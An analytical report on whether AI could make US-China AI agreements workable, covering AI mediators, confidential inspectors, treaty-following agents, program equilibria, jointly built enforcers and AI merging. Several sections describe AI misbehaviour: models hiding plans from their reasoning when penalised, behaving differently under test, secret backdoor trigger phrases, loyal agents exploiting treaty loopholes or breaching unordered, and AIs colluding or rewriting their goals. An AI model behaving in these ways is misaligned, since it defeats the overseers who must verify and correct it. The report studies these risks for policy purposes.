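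The choice of model makes a large difference. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. All three attacked civilian targets, but LLaMA 3.1 did so about 3.5 times per crisis and Gemini 2.5 less than once. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. A short test at the start of a negotiation might therefore fail to show how a delegate would behave after weeks of pressure.

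Payne also describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that he ran with a colleague. OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that hostile opponents exploited them, Gemini took advantage of cooperative players, and Claude adapted to its opponents. These results fit Dafoe's distinction between friendliness and cooperative skill.

### From tests to treaties

The mediation experiments mostly measured whether people accepted a proposal. In the web domain sale, accepting was safe because the new terms were binding. With an AI treaty, each side could sign and then cheat, and a government that planned to cheat would be especially willing to sign. A high acceptance rate would therefore be weak evidence that the parties would keep the agreement.

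The mediators in these experiments also had unusually good information. Hale and Gratch gave theirs both sides' stated preferences and paid the sellers according to those preferences, so the sellers had no reason to lie about them. Yang and Nyarko's mediator asked its questions after the price was settled. The experiments clearly show that AI can find trades that people overlook, but they do not test whether it can get the truth from a party that gains by lying, which is the difficulty Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem describes.

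The games between AI agents allow lying and betrayal but leave out most of what might prevent them. Payne's and Chupilkin's players had no mediator or inspectors. Their high rates of conflict show what can happen when AI agents have to rely on each other's word, which a serious treaty would be designed to avoid.

A more useful experiment would combine the two approaches. Two teams would negotiate a limit, each with secrets to hide and a reward for exceeding the limit unnoticed. Inspectors would catch some of the cheating. The researchers would compare an AI mediator with an experienced human one and with none, and count how many agreements the teams kept as well as how many they signed. They would need about 170 negotiations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 50% to 35%. That is feasible with paid volunteers but would be very hard to arrange with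 serving diplomats.

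## How AI could make promises binding

A mediator can find a deal that two governments like, but either can still break it once that is in its interest. Researchers have suggested several ways AI could help solve this commitment problem. An AI system could inspect a rival's secrets without passing them on. AI agents could refuse orders that violate a treaty. Software could make one side's restraint depend automatically on the other's. Most ambitiously, rivals could build an AI system together and give it the power to enforce their agreement. Each proposal would require governments to give up more control than the one before.

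Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI might help with commitment problems much more than people realise, but that nobody should count on it. Wiblin was more sceptical. He said people have failed to solve this problem since the beginning of history, so hoping for a solution isn't really a strategy.

### An inspector that forgets

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks, a publication on national security, points out that such visits provided assurance but also opportunities for espionage. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

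An AI inspector might provide the assurance with less of the espionage. It would work like this:

1. The two governments agree on exact questions, such as whether any training run since March has exceeded the treaty's ceiling.
2. The inspected country opens its records to the AI system, which asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. The system sends both governments the same short report. It answers the questions and states how complete the records seemed and whether anyone had tried to mislead it.
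4. It deletes the records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes hardware that could support this. With it, each party supplies encrypted data that only one program can read, and every party can examine that program's code beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute has used tools of this kind to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy organisation.

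Short answers limit how much information can leak. A report that answers 20 questions with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" carries at most 32 bits, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up trillions of bits, so nobody could smuggle the model out through the report. But even one bit can be sensitive, such as whether a country's best model can break a particular code, so the governments would need to choose the questions carefully.

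The location of the machine is a harder problem. *zk-Agreements* (2025), which proposes secure hardware for checking private contracts, assumes that nobody physically tampers with the machine. It also sets aside most side-channel leaks, which are clues such as a computer's power use. A government that hosts the inspector for months is the kind of attacker these assumptions exclude. Washington has to worry about forged answers if the machine is in Beijing, but moving it to Washington creates a risk of leaks for Beijing.

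The inspector also needs a way to tell whether its surroundings are genuine. *Security awareness in LLM agents* told some agents that they were running in secure hardware, and gave others a tool to verify it. The tool matters because a host could easily put the same text into a fake environment. In the experiment, the tool's evidence referred to a security feature of Intel chips, which China might not accept as proof.

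Even with perfect hardware, an inspector sees only what the host shows it. A government with a hidden data centre will leave out that building's electricity bills. The inspector might notice that a company bought 40,000 chips and can account for only 30,000, but a government with good AI could forge consistent records. The inspector would therefore need evidence outside the host's control, such as satellite images and foreign companies' sales records.

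Deleting the evidence also makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose 5% of inspections involve a real breach, and the inspector catches 90% of breaches but wrongly accuses 5% of honest parties. In 1,000 inspections, it would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. After the deletion, nobody could tell which were which. To allow corrections, the inspected country could keep an encrypted copy of the evidence, and the report could include a digital fingerprint to show that nobody has altered the copy. A second inspector from another developer could then hear an appeal.

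Some doubt would remain, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. War on the Rocks notes that the figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgements about tolerable uncertainty rather than technical findings.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Cullen O'Keefe, then a lawyer at OpenAI, wanted to constrain AI systems themselves, whereas an inspector can only report on what people and machines have done. In *Law-Following AI 3*, he argues that AI agents willing to break the law would undermine agreements that companies or states make before advanced AI arrives, because those agents will carry out the agreements.

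He imagines two companies, X and Y, that agree to take the same safety precautions and share the profits from AGI. Y then builds an AGI agent and tells it to maximise the value of Y's shares. The agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would have trouble claiming its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. X can foresee all this, so it refuses the deal and keeps racing.

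O'Keefe suggests that both companies promise to use only law-following agents, allow inspections designed to prevent industrial espionage, and guard against one side alone having AI "super-lawyers". He admits that these measures would not be foolproof. He illustrates the stakes by comparison with Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for security assurances that Russia later violated.

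*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would look for provisions that might apply, interpret them, and consult an arbitration body's rulings if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if it exceeded an agreed level.

The level would have to be low. If it were 5%, an agent could take 1,000 actions that each had a 4% chance of breaching the treaty. It would probably breach the treaty about 40 times while following its instructions.

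Such agents would address a problem that AI makes worse. *Treaty-Following AI* calls loyal but lawless AI agents "henchmen". A henchman would not refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press, or hold back for fear of foreign sanctions or prosecution under the next government, as a soldier or official might. In one set of experiments, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Henchmen could also break a treaty without any order, because the breach would help their government. Other countries could not tell whether anyone had ordered it, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

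AI systems already have some of the legal skill this requires. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a prestigious contest in international law. The arguments received average to superior marks, including a few nearly perfect ones, though the judges thought their organisation was better than their legal analysis.

Even a skilled agent may not follow a treaty faithfully, however, because loyalty to its government gives it a motive to find loopholes. It might reason, for example, that the treaty binds only states and their officials, and so does not apply to an AI agent. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to close this loophole by writing into the treaty that the agents are covered and that each state is responsible for what its agents do. Other loopholes will be harder to foresee. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an American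 agent and a Chinese one might each interpret the same clause in its own government's favour.

Inspectors also cannot rely on an agent's written reasoning. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The models described the correct method for identifying these rules but did not use it, drawing instead on sources such as reports by non-profits. In other experiments, researchers penalised models for writing down plans to misbehave, and the models learned to leave those plans out of their reasoning. Governments could ignore the reasoning and test thousands of decisions instead, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

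*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter design that requires no legal judgement. An AI agent can act on the outside world only through a gate called the Airlock, and it must attach to every action a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong. The paper's example is an AI travel agent that may spend at most 2,000, share personal details only with a consulate and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. These limits hold even if a hacker takes over the agent, because the hacker cannot prove that a forbidden action keeps to the contract.

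The Airlock suits promises that people can state in numbers. It might work for a limit on the computing power used in training, if the meters are accurate. Nobody can define a promise not to endanger another country's security precisely enough to prove anything about it, so the Airlock would not work for that.

The biggest weakness of treaty-following agents is that a government can also use agents that don't follow treaties. It could show inspectors a thousand treaty-following agents and send the forbidden work to another ministry, which runs a model without the treaty training, or have people do the work. Treaty-following agents therefore need to be paired with something like the AI inspector to establish which systems a state is really using. They are most valuable when AI does so much of a government's work that the government cannot easily do without them.

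### Programs that read each other

The prisoner's dilemma would be easy to solve if each side could promise to hold back only if the other did. Computer programs can make such a promise if they can read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium in 2004, though Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the basic idea back to the 1980s.

Instead of choosing a move, each player hands in a program that will choose for it. Each program can read the other's code before it moves. Suppose B hands in a program with this rule: hold back if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise race. With the payoffs used earlier in the report, A has these options:

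| A's program | A's move | B's move | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program as B's | Holds back | Holds back | 3 |
| Always race | Races | Races | 1 |
| Always hold back | Holds back | Races | 0 |

A and B each do best by handing in the same program. Both then hold back, even though the game is played only once, with no court and no later rounds. If A changes its program to cheat, B's program races in response. Both programs always racing is also an equilibrium, so the players need to agree on the better one beforehand.

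Exact matching is fragile. If one programmer adds a single space, the programs are no longer identical and both race, although both players wanted to cooperate. Real AI systems would differ much more. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent on the climate at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Each gets 40,000 units if both give to the climate and 30,000 if both clean streets. If only one cleans streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each fund's AI may need code about its own causes, in which case the two programs would never match.

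Later work replaced matching with reasoning about what the other program will do. One type of program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows how two such programs can cooperate even though each needs a proof about the other. It states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can prove the claim itself. Here, the claim is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the claim would be true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is therefore provable, and the programs cooperate even if their code is quite different.

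Oesterheld found a simpler method in 2019. His program cooperates outright 1% of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. The 1% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. It always ends in cooperation, which each earlier level copies, so both programs cooperate. A program that always races gets an average payoff of 1.03 against this one, instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

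This is elegant, but a government could publish code that promises restraint and then tell its engineers to ignore it. The code would have to control something real, such as the licences that AI chips need to run, and each country would need proof that the published version was the one in use. The programs in these games are also short enough to analyse, whereas a modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and people who can read every one of them still may not know what the model will do.

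### Passwords that no test would find

This makes it possible to hide a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that makes the model switch sides. If the phrase is 20 random letters and digits, inspectors who tried a billion phrases a second for a thousand years would test about one in 400 billion of the possible phrases. Dafoe adds that a backdoor could defeat inspectors who look inside a model, because it could change the meaning of everything they had read there.

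In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, compared the problem to one with ordinary software. If Russia or China found one backdoor in Microsoft Windows, it could stop trusting Windows. But neither could find every flaw in such a large product, so finding nothing would not show that Windows was safe.

Wiblin suggested that two countries could share all the training data, retrain the model separately and check that they got the same result. Shulman thought this was too optimistic. People have deliberately put vulnerabilities into open-source software, where anyone can read the code, and poisoned training data would produce the same poisoned model in both countries. He still thought more records would help, since a saboteur would have more chances to slip up.

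The country that is ahead may not want to share its model at all, because the model gives it bargaining power. Shulman suggests that the lagging country could then use its own weaker models to cross-examine the leader's model and demand evidence for each step, since checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it. Redwood Research tried something similar when it had GPT-4 write code with hidden backdoors and tested ways of catching them. The methods helped but did not catch every backdoor.

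Shulman argues that governments should badly want to detect backdoors, since a contractor that supplied an army's AI could otherwise use a code word to turn it against the state. But Dafoe and Wiblin discussed how a country might also put a backdoor in its own military models so that they would turn on any thief who ran them. Even a rumour of such a backdoor could deter theft, though it would also give a rival good reason to distrust any model that the country offered to share.

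### An enforcer built by both sides

Dafoe credits Shulman with the most compelling account he has heard of how AI could solve commitment problems. Two rivals would have their AI systems build a third from scratch, in a way that let each side verify that it had no backdoor or secret bias. The rivals would then hand power to it.

Others have taken the idea further, arguing that neither the United States nor China would trust any human institution with enough force to restrain it. An AI system might earn that trust if it reliably followed a fixed set of rules. It would not retire, lose an election or take a job with either country. It could check private information as well as punish cheating. The two countries' own AI systems could train it together and inspect each other's work, and the countries could hold the finished model in joint custody.

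Rivals have created an authority over themselves before. The American states gave a federal government control of the army, and the members of the European Union have given up parts of their sovereignty. But the American states had just fought a war on the same side. When some of them tried to leave 72 years after the federal government was formed, it took a civil war to bring them back.

The plainest reason to reject an AI enforcer for now is that one strong enough to discipline two great powers would also be able to disempower humanity. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that today's training methods do not produce agents that people could trust not to use that ability. The break-ins of July 2026 suggest that this was still true eight months later.

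Sabotage is a danger even if the training methods improve. Either country could slip a few poisoned documents into the shared data, or corrupt the tools that both sides use to look for poison, so the checks themselves need checking. Suppose that five checks would each miss an act of sabotage 30% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, all five would miss it only 0.24% of the time. But if there was also a 5% chance that all five shared a hidden flaw that made them miss it, they would all miss it more than 5% of the time, and adding more checks with the same flaw would never bring that below 5%. The two countries would therefore gain more from building their checking tools independently than from adding more of the same kind.

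Timing is another difficulty. Shulman expects trust to be fairly easy once AI is a mature technology that every country can build from textbooks. Trust is harder to establish earlier, when one side is ahead and the other cannot judge what it is being offered. Power is also shifting fastest then, so the need for an enforcer is greatest.

### How much distrust a deal can survive

Supporters reply that the enforcer only has to be better than what the parties would face without it, which might be a war or permanent inferiority within months.

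The earlier example of a prize worth 200 shows how far this goes. B expects 70 from fighting now. A has promised B 80 in total, but could get away with giving B only 19 if nobody enforced the promise. If there is a probability *q* that A has secretly captured the enforcer, B should accept the deal when

80(1 − *q*) + 19*q* ≥ 70

This holds as long as *q* is below about 16%. B can therefore accept an enforcer it has quite serious doubts about, provided B would lose only its share if the enforcer failed.

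An armed enforcer is different, because B could lose its independence if the enforcer failed. If B counts that as a loss of 500, it should accept the enforcer only if the chance of capture is below 1.7%. If B would lose 40 by fighting instead of 10, the limit rises to 6.9%. So the supporters are right that a worse alternative makes an imperfect enforcer acceptable. But in this example, arming the enforcer raises the level of trust B needs by much more than the danger of war lowers it.

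The reply also has less force for a country that expects to win. If A thinks it will soon have a decisive advantage, going without a deal looks better to it every month. B might respond by threatening to act while it still can, which could persuade A to negotiate or start the war both wanted to avoid.

### Who holds the off switch?

In November 2026 political and business leaders were moving away from giving AI such power, at least in public. On November 25 Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge.

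Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Five days after the report appeared, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, much as Xi had done in Washington and Shenzhen.

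Enforcing a treaty involves work on both sides of Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing. Measuring how much computing power a data centre uses is a task, but deciding that China has broken the treaty, and punishing it, is much closer to governing.

Supporters of an AI enforcer expect leaders' resistance to the idea to fade. They argue that as armies and economies become automated, leaders will already depend on AI for vital work, and the systems they trust will explain why a deal is better than the alternative. This may happen, but the deal would then depend on whether leaders can trust the AI advising them. A president who gives up control because an AI system recommends it needs to be very sure that nobody has tampered with that system. Leaders who have just promised voters that humans will stay in charge would also find the decision hard to defend.

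A government that can switch off the AI enforcer whenever it likes can still break its promise, so the promise is not binding. Similarly, Shulman says that in an automated army, AI that refuses an order to overthrow democracy is no use if it will let someone illegally reprogram it to obey. But people who worry about losing control of AI most fear a system that resists being reprogrammed.

A switch with two keys would reduce the conflict. Humans would remain collectively in charge, because the United States and China could shut the enforcer down together, but neither could do it alone. However, if a malfunction happened to favour one side, that side might refuse to turn its key. The countries could instead let either one withdraw after a notice period, as many treaties do, but six months' notice would offer little protection if six months of progress can decide the race.

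They could also give the AI system much less to control. Each country might hand over a valuable deposit, such as money or chips, which the system would give to the other side if it found a breach and a human panel rejected the appeal. This needs no weapons and leaves the final decision to people. But in the example of the prize worth 200, A gains 61 by breaking its promise, so its deposit would have to be worth more than 61, or nearly a third of the prize. Deposits therefore suit smaller promises, such as reporting accidents or admitting inspectors, better than a promise to share power over superintelligence.

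## Whether advanced AI would solve the problem by itself

Mediators, inspectors and joint enforcers would take deliberate work to build. That work might be unnecessary if AI that is good at everything else also turns out to be good at cooperating. Dafoe calls the strongest version of this idea the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently general AI will cooperate so well that it solves global coordination problems as a by-product.

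Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that if the hypothesis is true, people can concentrate on making AI safe and leave the rest to AGI. If it is false, they could make AI safe and still end up with great powers fighting a devastating conflict using AI systems that faithfully follow their orders. He thinks good coordination could also make up for incomplete safety. If people could trust AI models only up to a certain level of ability, a well-coordinated world could stop there, but a divided one probably wouldn't.

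A modest version of the hypothesis, that advanced AI will have some cooperative skill, is almost certainly right. Dafoe expects nearly any path to advanced AI to produce some, because an AI agent that can't reach agreements would be bad at many jobs. The disagreement is about how much cooperative skill will develop and how soon.

### Copies and track records

AI systems have an advantage over human negotiators because they can communicate quickly and their track records can be tested. Unlike humans, they can also negotiate with exact copies of themselves.

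In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side scored 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced, and a side that raced alone scored 4. An agent that thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability *s* can expect 3*s* from holding back and 4(1 − *s*) + *s* from racing. Holding back is better if *s* is above two thirds, and *s* is close to 1 against an exact copy.

Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that this reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one should expect if one takes it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so under this theory it should race. Philosophers have argued about the two theories since 1969. Some ways of training AI produce agents that lean towards one theory and some towards the other, so copies won't cooperate automatically. The United States and China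 are also unlikely to let the same model represent them both.

### Merging instead of trading

More radically, AI systems could merge. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared them with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and some deals fail because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners instead of themselves. Two AIs could merge by creating a third AI that pursues a combination of their goals, which might be much more attractive to them than merging is to companies.

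Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued that AIs would probably coordinate far more easily than people for reasons like this. In the example of the prize worth 200, A will soon be strong enough to break any promise it makes to B. But if their AI systems hand everything to a successor that devotes 60% of the prize to A's goals and 40% to B's, no separate A system remains to break the promise.

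Merging doesn't explain why A's share should be 60%. A expects 110 from a contest and B expects 70, so any share for A between 55% and 65% is better for both. Each side will push for the end of that range that favors it and has a reason to exaggerate what it could get by fighting. Critics also doubt that advanced AI will have goals in a form that can be combined. A modern model has no list of goals to average with another model's list. Defenders can reply that AIs whose goals are easier to isolate would outcompete the rest, because they could merge. This may be true in the long run, but it gives little reason to expect such goals in the first systems powerful enough to matter.

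An AI might also make itself a better partner without merging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AGI might change its own goals to bargain and make promises more effectively. An AGI that valued keeping its word as an end in itself would be easier to trust, provided that others could see at least part of its goals, but the ability to change its goals would also help it make threats.

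Both routes conflict with the plan of solving safety and leaving the rest to AGI. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut it down or change how it works. Dai noted in a 2019 post that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't, or with one that answers to different people. An AI that rewrites its own goals to win a bargain is also close to what alignment research is meant to prevent. A safe American system would therefore need its government's approval to merge with a Chinese one, and the two governments would still have to decide whether they trust the result.

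### Strangers to each other

Dafoe also sees reasons why AI systems might cooperate worse than people. Human negotiators share a biology and much of a culture. They can often read each other's faces, and two democracies can learn about each other from their newspapers. They also know roughly what other people want. Most people, for example, wouldn't bet everything they own on a coin toss, but an AI might value its second billion dollars as much as its first and take the bet.

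AI systems could also be opaque to one another. A developer can examine its own model's internals, but it has little reason to let a rival examine them during a negotiation, and a backdoor could mislead a rival that did.

These worries apply most to AI with goals that nobody chose. If an AI delegate is loyal to its government, the other side has to work out what that government wants, which diplomats have long done. Leading models also learn from much of the same human writing, so they may be less alien to each other than Dafoe's argument suggests. However, a loyal delegate can still produce a bad result.

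### Loyal systems that fail one another

Conitzer and Oesterheld's two agents, who undercut each other's quality from 7 down to 0, show how little disagreement it takes to prevent cooperation. The agent that chooses the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, but the undercutting would happen even if that bonus were small relative to the stakes. Suppose the scale runs to 700 and the bonus stays at 4. Two agents that choose 700 get 702 each, so the bonus is under 1% of what is at stake. Either can still gain one point by choosing 699, so the undercutting begins again and the only stable outcome is still 0.

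Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up at 0. Intelligence alone doesn't prevent this, because the agents reach 0 by following the reasoning to its conclusion. They need some way to change the game, such as a binding promise.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder hypothetical case in San Francisco. Three competing AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has worked as intended.

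Trivedi and colleagues doubt that larger models will become cooperative in the way that they became better at reasoning and coding, and they blame how companies develop AI. Companies train models on fixed collections of text, adjust them with reward models that no longer change, and measure progress on fixed tests, none of which react to what the model does. People, institutions and other AI systems do react once a model is in use, and the more aggressively it exploits a pattern in their past behaviour, the sooner they change that behaviour. Even a superintelligence couldn't simply predict everyone's reactions, because people who expect the prediction may respond to it.

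Trivedi and colleagues' argument is about a training method, and they support it with examples rather than a direct test. Developers could change the method by training and testing models against opponents that adapt. If Trivedi and colleagues are right, developers can still give models cooperative skill, but they will have to work for it.

The paper also considers whether competition would solve the problem, since users and regulators might abandon AI that cooperates badly. It argues that selection favours cooperation only when partners can recognise each other, meet repeatedly, build reputations and have time to adjust before much damage is done. Washington and Beijing meet the first two conditions but may not have enough time to adjust.

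### Different ideas of a fair deal

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI systems might come into conflict, has made the most detailed case that very capable bargainers could fail to reach a deal. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have blundered into nuclear war over Cuba, even if each was loyal to his country, because they might have had incompatible ideas about which deals were acceptable.

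Suppose an American and a Chinese AI system are dividing benefits worth 100. The American system follows the principle that shares should match computing power, which would give the United States 64. The Chinese system follows the principle that equals should split evenly, which would give China 50. Both principles are reasonable and neither side is bluffing, but the demands add up to 114.

A party known to accept any offer will receive bad ones, so a firm policy of rejecting unfair offers can be useful, even if it means refusing 36 when the alternative is war. AI could also pick up such a policy by imitating people, whose standards of fairness differ. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Torges cites research in which average offers were usually 42–48% among Western university students but ranged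 from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

AI systems could also start with different assumptions about each other. Suppose A threatens B with harm worth 100 unless B makes a concession worth 30. B should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the threat is real. A believes B puts the chance at 50%, so it irrevocably commits to the threat. B actually puts it at 20% and refuses, so A carries out a threat it did not expect to carry out. Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that making AI somewhat better at commitment could therefore increase conflict by making threats more tempting.

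The two systems could look for a rule to settle such clashes, but any rule would favour one of them, so they would first have to bargain over the rule. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". As a partial remedy, Clifton suggests a chain of fallbacks, in which the systems try a second procedure if their demands clash, and a third if their demands about the second clash too. Or both systems might be reasonable enough to agree on a principle through discussion. But somebody has to build in the fallbacks, and training is not guaranteed to make the systems that reasonable.

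Torges thinks that today's developers are better placed to do this than the systems that will succeed them, partly because they know less. A developer that can't tell which bargaining rule will favour it has little reason to fight over the choice, but can easily see the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Developers could agree to use compatible training environments and rewards, or build a single system together. A third party might also sell a bargaining module that they all adopt because it works well.

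In Torges's simple model, developers reliably coordinate when one moves first and the others adapt to its choice. In a close race, each may choose its approach before seeing what the others have done. The United States and China would be in that position if each trained its delegates in secret.

### Help that arrives too late

Even if advanced AI eventually makes cooperation easy, it might do so only after the race is over. Clifton points out that AI may become able to start a destructive conflict well before it can inspect a rival system or design a trustworthy successor. During that period, AI systems might be little better than people at solving commitment problems. A developer could try to make its AI easier for others to inspect, but this would take time, and falling behind in the race might be disastrous.

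So far, harmful AI abilities have tended to arrive before the tools for cooperation. By July 2026 AI agents could break into companies, while most of the devices for checking compliance with an AI treaty were still only designs. One reason may be that companies have spent vastly more on capable agents than anyone has spent on treaty verification.

AI also has to improve coordination faster than it raises the reward for cheating. Suppose a country that breaks an agreement keeps what it gains, but loses 40 if inspectors catch it. With a 50% chance of detection, the agreement deters any country that would gain less than 20. Perfect detection would raise that threshold to 40. If AI makes inspections perfect but also raises the gain from 15 to 45, a country that used to comply will now cheat.

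Detection can't improve beyond 100%, but the reward for cheating has no such limit, so the penalty would have to grow too. It might grow without anyone planning it, because a country that is cut off from a partner's technology loses more as that technology improves. But this wouldn't deter a country that was about to win outright and would no longer need partners.

### Why some deals have to come early

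Waiting for better AI can also rule out deals that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two equally matched sides compete for a winner-take-all prize of 100. Both are risk-averse and value any prize at its square root, so they value 100 at 10. An even chance of winning is then worth 5 to each side, the same as having 25 for certain, so both would much rather have 50 each. But once one side has won, it has no reason to hand over half.

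The room for a deal shrinks as the result becomes clearer:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The leader stops accepting an even split when its chance of winning passes about 71%. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with more cautious parties. The United States and China each have 10 units of resources now, and unless they share, each will end up with either 10,000 or 1. If they value every tenfold increase equally, a 50% chance of winning is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while sharing equally would give each 5,000. The leader would then accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%.

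The argument depends on both sides being cautious and realistic about their chances. In the first example, if each thought it had a 75% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56, so they could not agree. If a government valued every unit equally, it would value the gamble as much as the split and would want a deal only to avoid the harm and expense of the contest. AI delegates would also need to share their governments' caution, because one with the appetite for risk that Dafoe describes might reject a deal its government wanted.

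Signing early also doesn't solve the commitment problem, since the eventual winner can gain 50 by breaking the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two countries could keep their strength in balance as they grow, so that neither is ever in a position to gain this way. They could also install AI systems that would enforce the terms against their own side. The first plan fails if one country can secretly develop a decisive technology, and the second relies on enforcement systems that nobody has tested. The best time to sign may therefore come before anyone can make the agreement binding.

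### The case for waiting

People who sign permanent agreements early may not understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Officials dividing up future wealth from AI could be just as badly informed. They might also be wrong about what is morally important, and a permanent agreement would stop them from correcting the mistake when AI helped people understand morality better.

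An expiry date would limit the damage. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible. But whoever is ahead when an agreement expires can demand better terms, so both sides may start racing as the date approaches. Other safeguards include a cap on how much anyone can sign away, and a clause that cancels the agreement if a future AI model that both sides accept judges the deal to have been unwise from the start.

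Refusing to sign can also have permanent results. If one country wins everything, its victory may last as long as any treaty and leave nobody with the power to correct its mistakes. It therefore seems wiser to reach an early agreement on how to divide power, and to leave open how each side will use its share. Forethought also considers resource-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of early deal, but the hardest to achieve.

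### Three bets

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people who have thought hard about these questions disagree about what to do. He would invest early in AI's cooperative skill. He would rather have AI that is very good at cooperation and mediocre at materials science than the reverse, because society has to coordinate to cope with rapid technological change. He compares this to work on safety, which companies would also do to some extent anyway, but perhaps too late.

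He says that Shulman and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agree that AGI systems need to cooperate well but expect the skill to come as a by-product, so they see less need to fund it separately. He says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would prefer AI to be socially and strategically simple. Such AI could still discover medicines and materials, and it would be easier to control because it would be less able to outwit people.

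Keeping AI socially unskilled would be hard with current methods. Dafoe notes that the best language model for poetry is often also the best for history and for writing emails, because what it learns in one area helps in others. A model trained on most of what people have written will have been trained on a great deal about persuasion and bargaining, and companies will pay for agents that can negotiate. Still, the worry behind keeping AI socially unskilled is serious, since AI systems that cooperate well with each other might also collude against people.

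The by-product view could be right that advanced AI will eventually bring cooperative skill, but still be a poor guide to policy because the skill could come too late. Dafoe guesses that without any funding for safety, companies might have developed today's main alignment techniques about two years later, when customers demanded them. A similar delay in cooperative skill would once have seemed unimportant, but if the November 2026 forecasts are right, two years could cover most of the period in which an agreement would be useful.

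Companies will also develop some kinds of cooperative AI sooner than others. They can make plenty of money from an agent that negotiates with suppliers, but very little from an AI inspector that both the US and Chinese governments would trust. Public funding for cooperative AI would probably achieve more if it went to the inspector.

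## Harms that better cooperation could bring

Cooperation, by definition, makes the parties to an agreement better off. Dafoe pointed out to 80,000 Hours that this definition doesn't account for the effects on anyone else. Schools forbid students to cooperate in exams, and nobody wants criminals to work together more efficiently. Tools that help the United States and China reach an agreement could also help people reach agreements that harm the rest of the world.

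### Countries outside the room

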